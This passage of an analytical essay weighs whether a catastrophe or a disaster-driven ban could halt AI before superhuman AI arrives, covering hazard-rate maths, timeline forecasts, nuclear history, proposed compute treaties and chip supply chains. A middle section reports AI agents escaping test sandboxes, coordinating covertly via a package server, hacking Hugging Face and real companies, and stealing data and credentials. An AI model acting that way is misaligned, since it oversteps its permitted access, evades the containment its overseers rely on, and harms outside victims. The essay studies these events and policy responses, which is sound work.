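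His argument is partly statistical. Suppose that a thousand people can make and release a virus that could devastate civilization, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that somebody does it is about 1 percent a year. If better tools gave a million people the same ability, we would expect about ten releases a year, even if nobody became more malicious. A single release of a sufficiently contagious virus might be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold, whereas hundreds of people would have to act if each used a weapon that destroys one city.

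Even if the hypothesis is true, the catastrophe may not come before superhuman AI. Bostrom gives no date for the black ball, which could be an invention of the twenty-third century or superhuman AI itself. A disaster could also meet his definition of devastation without halting AI development. An economy half the size of today's would be about as large as the world economy of the early 2000s, when companies were already making advanced computer chips. Survivors would presumably remember how to train an AI, just as the survivors in his story about easy nuclear weapons pass on the secret and can use it again once they have glass and electricity.

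Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable. We can't test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a city with firefighters and fire-resistant buildings. Nielsen suspects that people's opinions about the hypotheses largely reflect intuitions from their own field of expertise.

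Civilization has survived every invention so far, but that is weak evidence that it will survive future ones. An imaginary planet that Nielsen describes shows why. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fires do not normally start there, so the inhabitants have probably never seen one. But if a chemist made a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium might catch fire, draw more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide and burn across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example illustrates how deliberate research could uncover a danger that had never appeared by chance.

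In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to comparing invention to random draws from an urn, because each technology builds on earlier ones. Researchers might therefore map which lines of work lead to dangerous inventions, and governments could control those lines before they produced those inventions. The objection is reasonable, but such a map is still a long way off, and a detailed one would also help people looking for dangerous technologies.

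Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule helps create the people who want to destroy civilization. If so, the intensive surveillance Bostrom considers as a remedy could make the danger worse. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The example is vivid, but because it is fictional, it is hardly evidence for the claim.

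None of these objections gives much reason to think that existing nuclear weapons and viruses are less dangerous. A familiar technology could cause the catastrophe, so the catastrophe-first view does not depend on an undiscovered black ball. It is harder to say whether the catastrophe would come before a war over superhuman AI.

### A race between two hazard rates

Suppose that a catastrophe severe enough to halt AI development has a constant hazard rate *h*<sub>c</sub>, and that superhuman AI has a constant hazard rate *h*<sub>a</sub>. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that progress toward one does not affect the other. In any short period, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is therefore its share of the combined rate:

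*h*<sub>c</sub> / (*h*<sub>c</sub> + *h*<sub>a</sub>).

We can calculate *h*<sub>a</sub> from a forecaster's median, the date by which the forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. If the hazard is constant, *h*<sub>a</sub> is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until the median. A median 50 years away gives about 1.4 percent a year, and a median 5 years away gives about 13.9 percent. If a halting catastrophe has a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the chance that it comes first is about 27 percent with the 50-year median and 3.5 percent with the 5-year median.

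The 0.5 percent annual rate is only an illustration. No catastrophe since 1945 has been severe enough to halt an advanced technology worldwide for five years. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 67 percent, so the record is compatible with that rate, but also with much lower ones. If the median time to AI is five years, its hazard is almost 14 percent a year, and the catastrophe would need the same hazard to be equally likely to come first.

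A constant hazard is a crude assumption about AI. It implies that in every year that begins without superhuman AI, the chance of it arriving that year is the same. It also allows for long waits, which give a catastrophe more time to happen. With a five-year median, there is a one-in-four chance that superhuman AI will still not exist after ten years. If superhuman AI were certain to arrive in exactly 5 years, the chance that the catastrophe came first would be 2.5 percent, rising to 22 percent if the wait were exactly 50 years.

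The assumption of independence is probably wrong too. AI could help people design pathogens, or frighten governments into war. If AI progress raised the catastrophe hazard to 2 percent a year, the chance that a catastrophe comes first, given a five-year median for superhuman AI, would rise from 3.5 to about 13 percent. If the hazard stayed at 0.5 percent for three years and then rose to 2 percent, the chance would be about 9 percent. AI could also reduce the hazard by speeding up vaccine development.

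A war over AI should not be counted in *h*<sub>c</sub>, but it could also come first, so its hazard should be added to the denominator. If that hazard were 1 percent a year, the chance that another catastrophe came before both the war and superhuman AI would fall from 27 percent to 17 percent in the 50-year case and barely change in the five-year case.

### When superhuman AI might arrive

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match or exceed human professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AGI by 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the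 cost of human labor. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be some time after it was first built.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had a much earlier median. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, though their median had once been 50 years away. The 2029 and 2033 forecasts happen to fit a constant hazard well, because a seven-year median implies a 25 percent chance within about three years.

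Neither forecast is specifically about superhuman AI, which has to outperform the best people rather than most professionals. It might arrive later than AGI, although perhaps not by much if AGI speeds up AI research. If we nevertheless use the forecasts as rough guides and count from 2026, the formula gives these chances that a halting catastrophe comes first:

| Forecast | Median wait | Catastrophe hazard of 0.5% a year | Catastrophe hazard of 2% a year |
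|---|---|---|---|
| Fast illustration | 5 years | 3.5% | 13% |
| Metaculus users | 7 years | 4.8% | 17% |
| Surveyed experts | 24 years | 15% | 41% |
| Slow illustration | 50 years | 27% | 59% |

Using the experts' forecast instead of the Metaculus users' changes the probability that another catastrophe comes first about as much as quadrupling the annual risk of catastrophe does. Under both forecasts, superhuman AI is more likely to come first, even if that risk is 2 percent a year.

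Leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the surveyed experts do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Company leaders see AI systems before release, but they also have a financial interest in high expectations.

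The panel has since raised its expectations. Among experts who took part in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the share who thought AI would most likely turn out to be as important as electricity by 2040 grew from 38 to 53 percent. The experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

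Forecasts of rapid AI progress can be too fast because they leave out disasters. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a rapid rise to superhuman AI in which each step is what seemed most likely to happen next. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that real projects usually take longer than forecasts made this way imply. A terrorist attack may interrupt them, or a war that a superpower starts with its neighbor. Each interruption may be unlikely in a given month, but the chance of at least one grows over time.

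Anyone who combines an AI forecast with a catastrophe hazard should therefore check whether the forecast already allows for catastrophes. The formula requires an estimate of how quickly superhuman AI would arrive if no catastrophe interrupted the work. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project separates the results of its models from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include further adjustments. If a forecaster has already moved the date back to allow for a war over Taiwan, adding the hazard of that war would count it twice.

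### A forecast from 2023

The most detailed estimate of how disasters might delay AI is part of a skeptical forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by that year. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work by robots, at roughly human cost or less. Superhuman AI could fail this test if it were too expensive. The forecast therefore allows more time for a disaster to happen first than a forecast about superhuman AI would.

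Three of the ten probabilities concern disasters. The estimate for war starts from other people's forecasts. It combines a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 with a 70 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year, which gives a 7 percent chance of a delay caused by nuclear war.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more worried about Taiwan's chip factories. In 2021, six forecasters with excellent records gave a median probability of 14 percent to a conflict between China and Taiwan that killed at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, this becomes 26 percent in 10 years and 36 percent in 15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated 36 percent as a reasonable estimate for an invasion, but the forecast also covered smaller conflicts, such as a naval clash, which could kill 100 people without affecting any chip factories.

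Taking these dangers together, they estimated a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. This left a 70 percent chance that war would not cause that delay. They had raised their estimate of war because they thought a country close to AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack by threatening their economies and security.

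Their figures for other disasters were lower. They cited an estimate that a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza has a roughly 1 percent chance each year, or 18 percent over 20 years, but they expected vaccines or a quick recovery to prevent a long delay in most cases. They gave natural pandemics a 5 percent chance of delaying AGI past the deadline and engineered pandemics another 5 percent, which left about a 90 percent chance that neither would. They estimated a 10 percent chance of a severe economic depression over 20 years and assumed that half of all depressions would delay AGI long enough to miss the deadline, which left a 95 percent chance of avoiding such a delay.

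Multiplying 70, 90 and 95 percent gives about 60 percent, so they implied a 40 percent chance that at least one of these disasters would make transformative AGI miss the deadline. That 40 percent includes delays as well as halts. They thought that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043 at all, it would probably do so in the last five years, so a disaster that delayed it by two or three years could push it past the date.

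In their rough forecast for 2100, the chance that war, pandemic or depression prevents transformative AGI by then falls to about 16 percent, even though the longer period leaves room for more disasters. They reasoned that the world could lose decades to a war and still develop AGI before the end of the century. Their estimates therefore give much more support to the claim that a disaster could delay AI than to the claim that it could stop AI for good.

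A war might also slow one country more than another. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a hypothetical war in which China gains control of Taiwan, the American AI boom collapses, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. If the post is right, the war would not halt AI development. A commenter replied that the end of trade between the two countries, together with attacks on power grids and computer networks, would delay both. Another commenter feared that if the two countries had similar amounts of computing power, neither could risk slowing down when its AI proved unsafe.

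Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that rare events become fairly likely over 20 years. A once-a-century event has an 18 percent chance of happening in that time, and the chance of at least one of five such events is 63 percent. Over five years, these chances fall to about 5 and 22 percent. If their 10 percent chance of nuclear war over 20 years is spread evenly, the chance in any five-year period is about 2.6 percent. They therefore advised readers who expected transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the disaster estimates substantially.

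Events have since weakened several of their assumptions. Many forecasters no longer think AI will take almost two decades to match human professionals, which leaves less time for another disaster to come first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that early AI would greatly speed up the development of better AI, partly because they saw money rather than brainpower as the main limit on research. Coding agents now do a substantial part of AI development, although chip factories and power plants still take a long time to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made all the leading AI chips in 2023, has begun to produce some of them in Arizona. Most still come from Taiwan, but an invasion of the island would no longer cut off the entire supply.

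The five-year period in the Taiwan forecast ended in July 2026 without the kind of conflict it described. This is only weak evidence that 14 percent was too high, since an event with that probability usually does not happen. Events also have not refuted the claim that progress toward AGI makes war more likely. If that claim is correct, war is more likely in any one year now than it was when AGI seemed 20 years away, which would partly offset the shorter time left for a war to come first.

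## The case that a smaller disaster could bring a ban

A disaster could prevent a war over superhuman AI without crippling civilization if it frightened governments into banning the technology. The chip factories and the knowledge of how to train AI would survive, but no major government would let anyone use them to build superhuman AI. Smaller disasters are more common than civilization-wrecking ones, so this could happen sooner than a nuclear war that destroys the chip industry. But a smaller disaster is less certain to stop AI, because its effect depends on how people react.

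The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes close to this view in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that governments could prevent anyone from building superhuman AI but mainly lack the will. If that will comes in time, he expects it to come from "reality itself", as people realize what AI companies are really doing. A disaster would be one way for them to realize it.

A disaster could bring a ban only if people noticed the harm and investigators traced it to AI so clearly that nobody could blame only a careless employee or a foreign enemy. Governments would then need rules that let each check whether the others were complying. Otherwise, even a government terrified of superhuman AI might build it for fear that a rival was secretly doing so.

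### What earlier disasters changed

Nuclear accidents are hard to hide and easy to attribute. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but American regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for almost a year, tightened their safety rules, and approved no new reactor construction until 2012. The accident only partly explains the gap in construction approvals, because utilities had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. After a 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament resolved to close all of the country's reactors by 2010. By that year, Sweden had closed two of its twelve reactors, and parliament voted to let utilities replace the old ones.

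The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. But France kept building new ones, and the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, with the last running until December 2000. World production of nuclear electricity rose by more than half in the 20 years after the explosion. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed on two conventions about warning other countries of an accident and helping them afterward, but neither limited the reactors themselves.

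If AI followed this pattern, a few countries would give up frontier development for decades while the others carried on. That would not count as a halt, and the remaining rivals would have no reason to fear each other less.

Hiroshima came closer to producing a worldwide ban. The bomb killed roughly 100,000 people, and nobody doubted what had killed them. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

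The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and leave the controls for later. Each side asked the other to trust it during the transition. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan in December 1946, and the plan never took effect. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949. Both governments understood how terrible the weapon was, but they could not agree on who should become vulnerable first.

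Biological weapons show that governments can also give up a weapon without a disaster. When President Nixon renounced them in 1969, his advisers thought the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research might help poorer countries develop their own. That policy has lasted more than 50 years. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no routine inspections, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide its program. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. Biological weapons were easiest to give up for a government that had little use for them, and few governments think they have little use for AI.

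### The agents that escaped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents worked in "sandboxes", virtual computers meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 exercises that none of the company's models had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. They turned a server for software packages into a message board, where they shared ways to reach the internet and divided up the work. On July 11, they used previously unknown security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's computers. They later took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed, and the break-ins did not improve their scores.

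OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and brought in outside investigators. The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so these models did not have to escape. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that one model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public registry of Python code, and the software stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it.

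The incidents alarmed the industry, but they were a weak basis for a ban. Nobody died, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Attribution was also slow. Anthropic's earliest case happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor the victims knew about it until July. An OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant that was.

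Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*: "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is." If an AI agent caused a disaster, people might therefore blame criminals or a foreign government and call for retaliation instead of a ban.

### How companies and governments responded

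OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitors to check the reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools during this training or in tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

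Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped using its riskier training environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive did call for a slowdown in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.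 The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Government agencies mostly used powers they already had. In June, before any of the break-ins became public, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, then let it return about two weeks later with an extra safeguard. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation that covered safety incidents. Since August 2, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission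 planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. These measures may make companies more careful, but none limits how capable an AI system can become.

### A delay that no disaster caused

On November 30, Anthropic announced a slowdown unrelated to the break-ins. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, or how well its goals match what people want.

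Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect on AI progress. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Eli Lifland of the project thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could presumably use the extra weeks to find better methods and make up most of the lost time.

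Lifland expects more from rules that make companies wait before they use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up through a period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. Both delays are far shorter than the five years that would count as a halt.

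Competitors also can't confirm that Anthropic has slowed down, and a rival government could hardly base its security on a company's blog post. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the training begin. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where lying would be legally risky. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about the earlier pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

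### How an international halt would work

Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1987, and it lasted until 2019. Inspectors could count missiles, but they would find it harder to check how computer chips are used.

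The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more detailed plan, set out by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could still develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

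The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | Unrestricted |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

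To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, look for unusual power consumption and follow up on tips from whistleblowers. The coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone cheating on a large scale would therefore have to hide many more.

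Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking. Aguirre also wants to build limits into the chips and cap the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it.

Limits on computing power would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the lower threshold could achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. The plan therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues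 think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

Waiting for a disaster before building this system would be risky. By the time an AI causes one, somebody has already trained it and may have copied it. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. If the AI could also do AI research, it might find methods efficient enough to get around the limits on chips.

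Public alarm might also fade before governments had located the world's chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop AI development whenever they chose. Even governments that do not want a ban today could agree to prepare for one, so that after a disaster they would only have to decide to use the switch.

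### Could enforcing a ban start the war?

The coalition would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country still worked toward superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. After that, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to earlier interventions against states that violated arms-control agreements. Some governments have used air strikes in such interventions.

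A ban could therefore cause the war it was supposed to prevent. If a nuclear-armed state refused to join, or inspectors caught it training a forbidden model, the coalition would have to either let the ban collapse or attack and risk a war over superhuman AI. Like the Terrans in de Garis's story, the coalition would believe that it had to act before the machine existed.

The coalition's options would depend heavily on how much time it had, because sanctions work slowly when they work at all. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear program in 2006, and Iran did not agree to detailed limits until 2015. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under sanctions since its first test in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Having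 only six months to respond would leave the coalition little time for peaceful pressure. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would also lose the AI they already use, which would make such an agreement harder to reach.

A ban also increases the reward for cheating. In an open race, a secret project might gain a lead of a few months. If everyone else had stopped for ten years, the same project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each member would know this and have reason to suspect the others. Mistaken suspicions can lead to war. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had, even though UN inspectors had found no stockpiles.

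Advocates of a halt reply that the alternatives are more dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an international halt and medium if governments mostly leave AI to private companies. They rate it as high if the United States races for dominance or if countries restrain one another through threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low rating assumes that the major powers have accepted the halt. It does not cover the risk of war if one of them refused.

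Few countries could refuse a ban for long if the United States and China both supported it. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so the countries backing the ban could cut off supplies to a country that had no chip industry of its own. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but makes few advanced chips, so they might be able to stop a Russian project by keeping chips out of the country, without attacking it. The Russian government would also have some reason to cooperate, since an AI that escaped human control would endanger Russians too.

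This reply fails if the country that refuses is China or the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland suggests that in that case the United States should pause and try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Failed talks would then lead back to a race instead of directly to war, but some ways of slowing China down, such as sabotage, could still start a war.

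Whether a ban is worth some risk of war depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Eliminating a risk of that size would save, on average, 820 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the ban also made a war that killed 2 billion people more likely, it would save lives on average as long as the chance of that war rose by less than 41 percentage points. If cheating or an early collapse meant that the ban lowered the risk of extinction by only 2 points, that limit would fall to about 8 points. A weak ban that members enforce by bombing each other could therefore be worse than no ban, even if the danger of extinction is serious.

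### Disasters that speed AI up

A disaster can also make governments want a dangerous technology more. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash program to build a Soviet bomb. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The US government responded by spending billions of dollars on defenses against biological weapons, and many more laboratories began working with dangerous germs. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had sent the letters.

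Some people reacted similarly to the break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents escaped human control, by arguing for wider access to powerful AI. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defense. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that companies and the government should expand access to AI for cyber defense. He expected China to match Anthropic's powerful Mythos model by early 2027.

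Stamos and Remler were talking about defense, and neither called for a race to superhuman AI. But a model that is better at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a rival government cannot easily tell which use its owner intends.

The reaction to a larger disaster would probably depend on whom people blamed. If a company lost control of its own AI and thousands of people died, many voters would want to stop the technology. If they believed a rival country had used AI to shut down their power grid, they would be more likely to demand that their own country build better AI. Two governments could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons while Soviet scientists were racing to build their own.

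## What a catastrophe would have to destroy, and how long AI would stay stopped

After a disaster, even a government determined to develop AI would be limited by the resources that survived. Developing frontier AI takes advanced chips, data centers, electricity, skilled people, money, and copies of existing models and code. A regional disaster could remove most of the world's capacity to make new chips, but it would be very unlikely to erase the models, because copies exist in too many places.

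### Chip factories

Taiwan made nearly two-thirds of the world's semiconductors in 2025, according to DW, and TSMC alone made more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips used for AI. TSMC has little spare capacity to make up for a loss. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said the AI industry is short of chips rather than power.

New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, and the plant reached high-volume production in late 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). TSMC built it in peacetime, with experienced engineers and suppliers in Taiwan ready to help. The company is now speeding up its move abroad, Semafor reports, but only one of its six planned Arizona plants is operating, according to *All-In on AI* by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In another analysis, the center expects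 Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories outside Taiwan and could take over some of the work. Samsung made a generation of Nvidia's graphics chips in 2020. But engineers would first have to adapt each chip's design to the new company's factories, which usually takes a year or more.

The supply of chipmaking machines is even more concentrated. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it took more than 20 years to turn the idea into a product factories could use. If ASML stopped work, the machines it has already sold would keep running for a while, but they need spare parts and regular service. An undamaged factory could fail for similar reasons. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* argues that China would gain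 little by capturing TSMC's plants, because they depend on foreign partners and constant software support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect sanctions after an invasion to shut down most AI chip production even if no wider war follows.

Such a supply chain can break even if most of its suppliers survive. Suppose a factory needs 100 different inputs, each from a single supplier, and each supplier independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving a disaster. The chance that all 100 survive is about 1 in 38,000. With two such suppliers for each input, the chance that the factory can still get everything is 37 percent, and with three it is 90 percent. Companies can rebuild or find substitutes, but production would not return to normal until they had done so for every missing input.

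### Installed chips and electricity

Chips already in data centers would keep working after the factories stopped. They generally last several years, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Most are also fairly new. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than two years old account for about 84 percent of the computing power ever sold. Even if a fifth of the chips failed every year and nobody could replace them, about a third would still work after five years.

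Analysts usually measure the world's stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 17.1 million in early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. By August it was about 20 million, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

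This stock is also concentrated, but in the United States rather than Taiwan. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Losing Taiwan would therefore leave nearly all installed chips untouched, and even losing every American data center would leave more than a quarter of the stock, or over 5 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including some they rent abroad.

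Companies can build data centers much faster than chip factories. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. But rebuilding data centers quickly would help only if the chips had survived or another country could supply them.

AI data centers used about 29.6 gigawatts of power in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent chip, including cooling and other equipment. A data center with 100,000 of these chips would need about 170 megawatts, or a sixth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. After a disaster, a government that considered AI vital could probably find that much power. A widespread grid failure would be more serious, because manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver a large transformer. Meanwhile, a data center can run on its own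 gas turbines, as the one in Memphis did at first, but only as long as it can get fuel.

### People, money and stored models

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research. If so, a disaster could kill a large share of them without killing a large share of humanity. But these researchers work in several countries, and AI coding agents can now do part of their job. Skilled chip workers may be harder to replace. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant, partly because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment.

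Money could disappear faster than anything else, since investors can withdraw it without any physical damage. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026. All except Microsoft spent more than their operations brought in, so the other four now depend partly on outside investors. A war over Taiwan would badly frighten those investors. Vision of Humanity reports that the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates such a war could cost the world economy $10 trillion, and a blockade $2.7 trillion.

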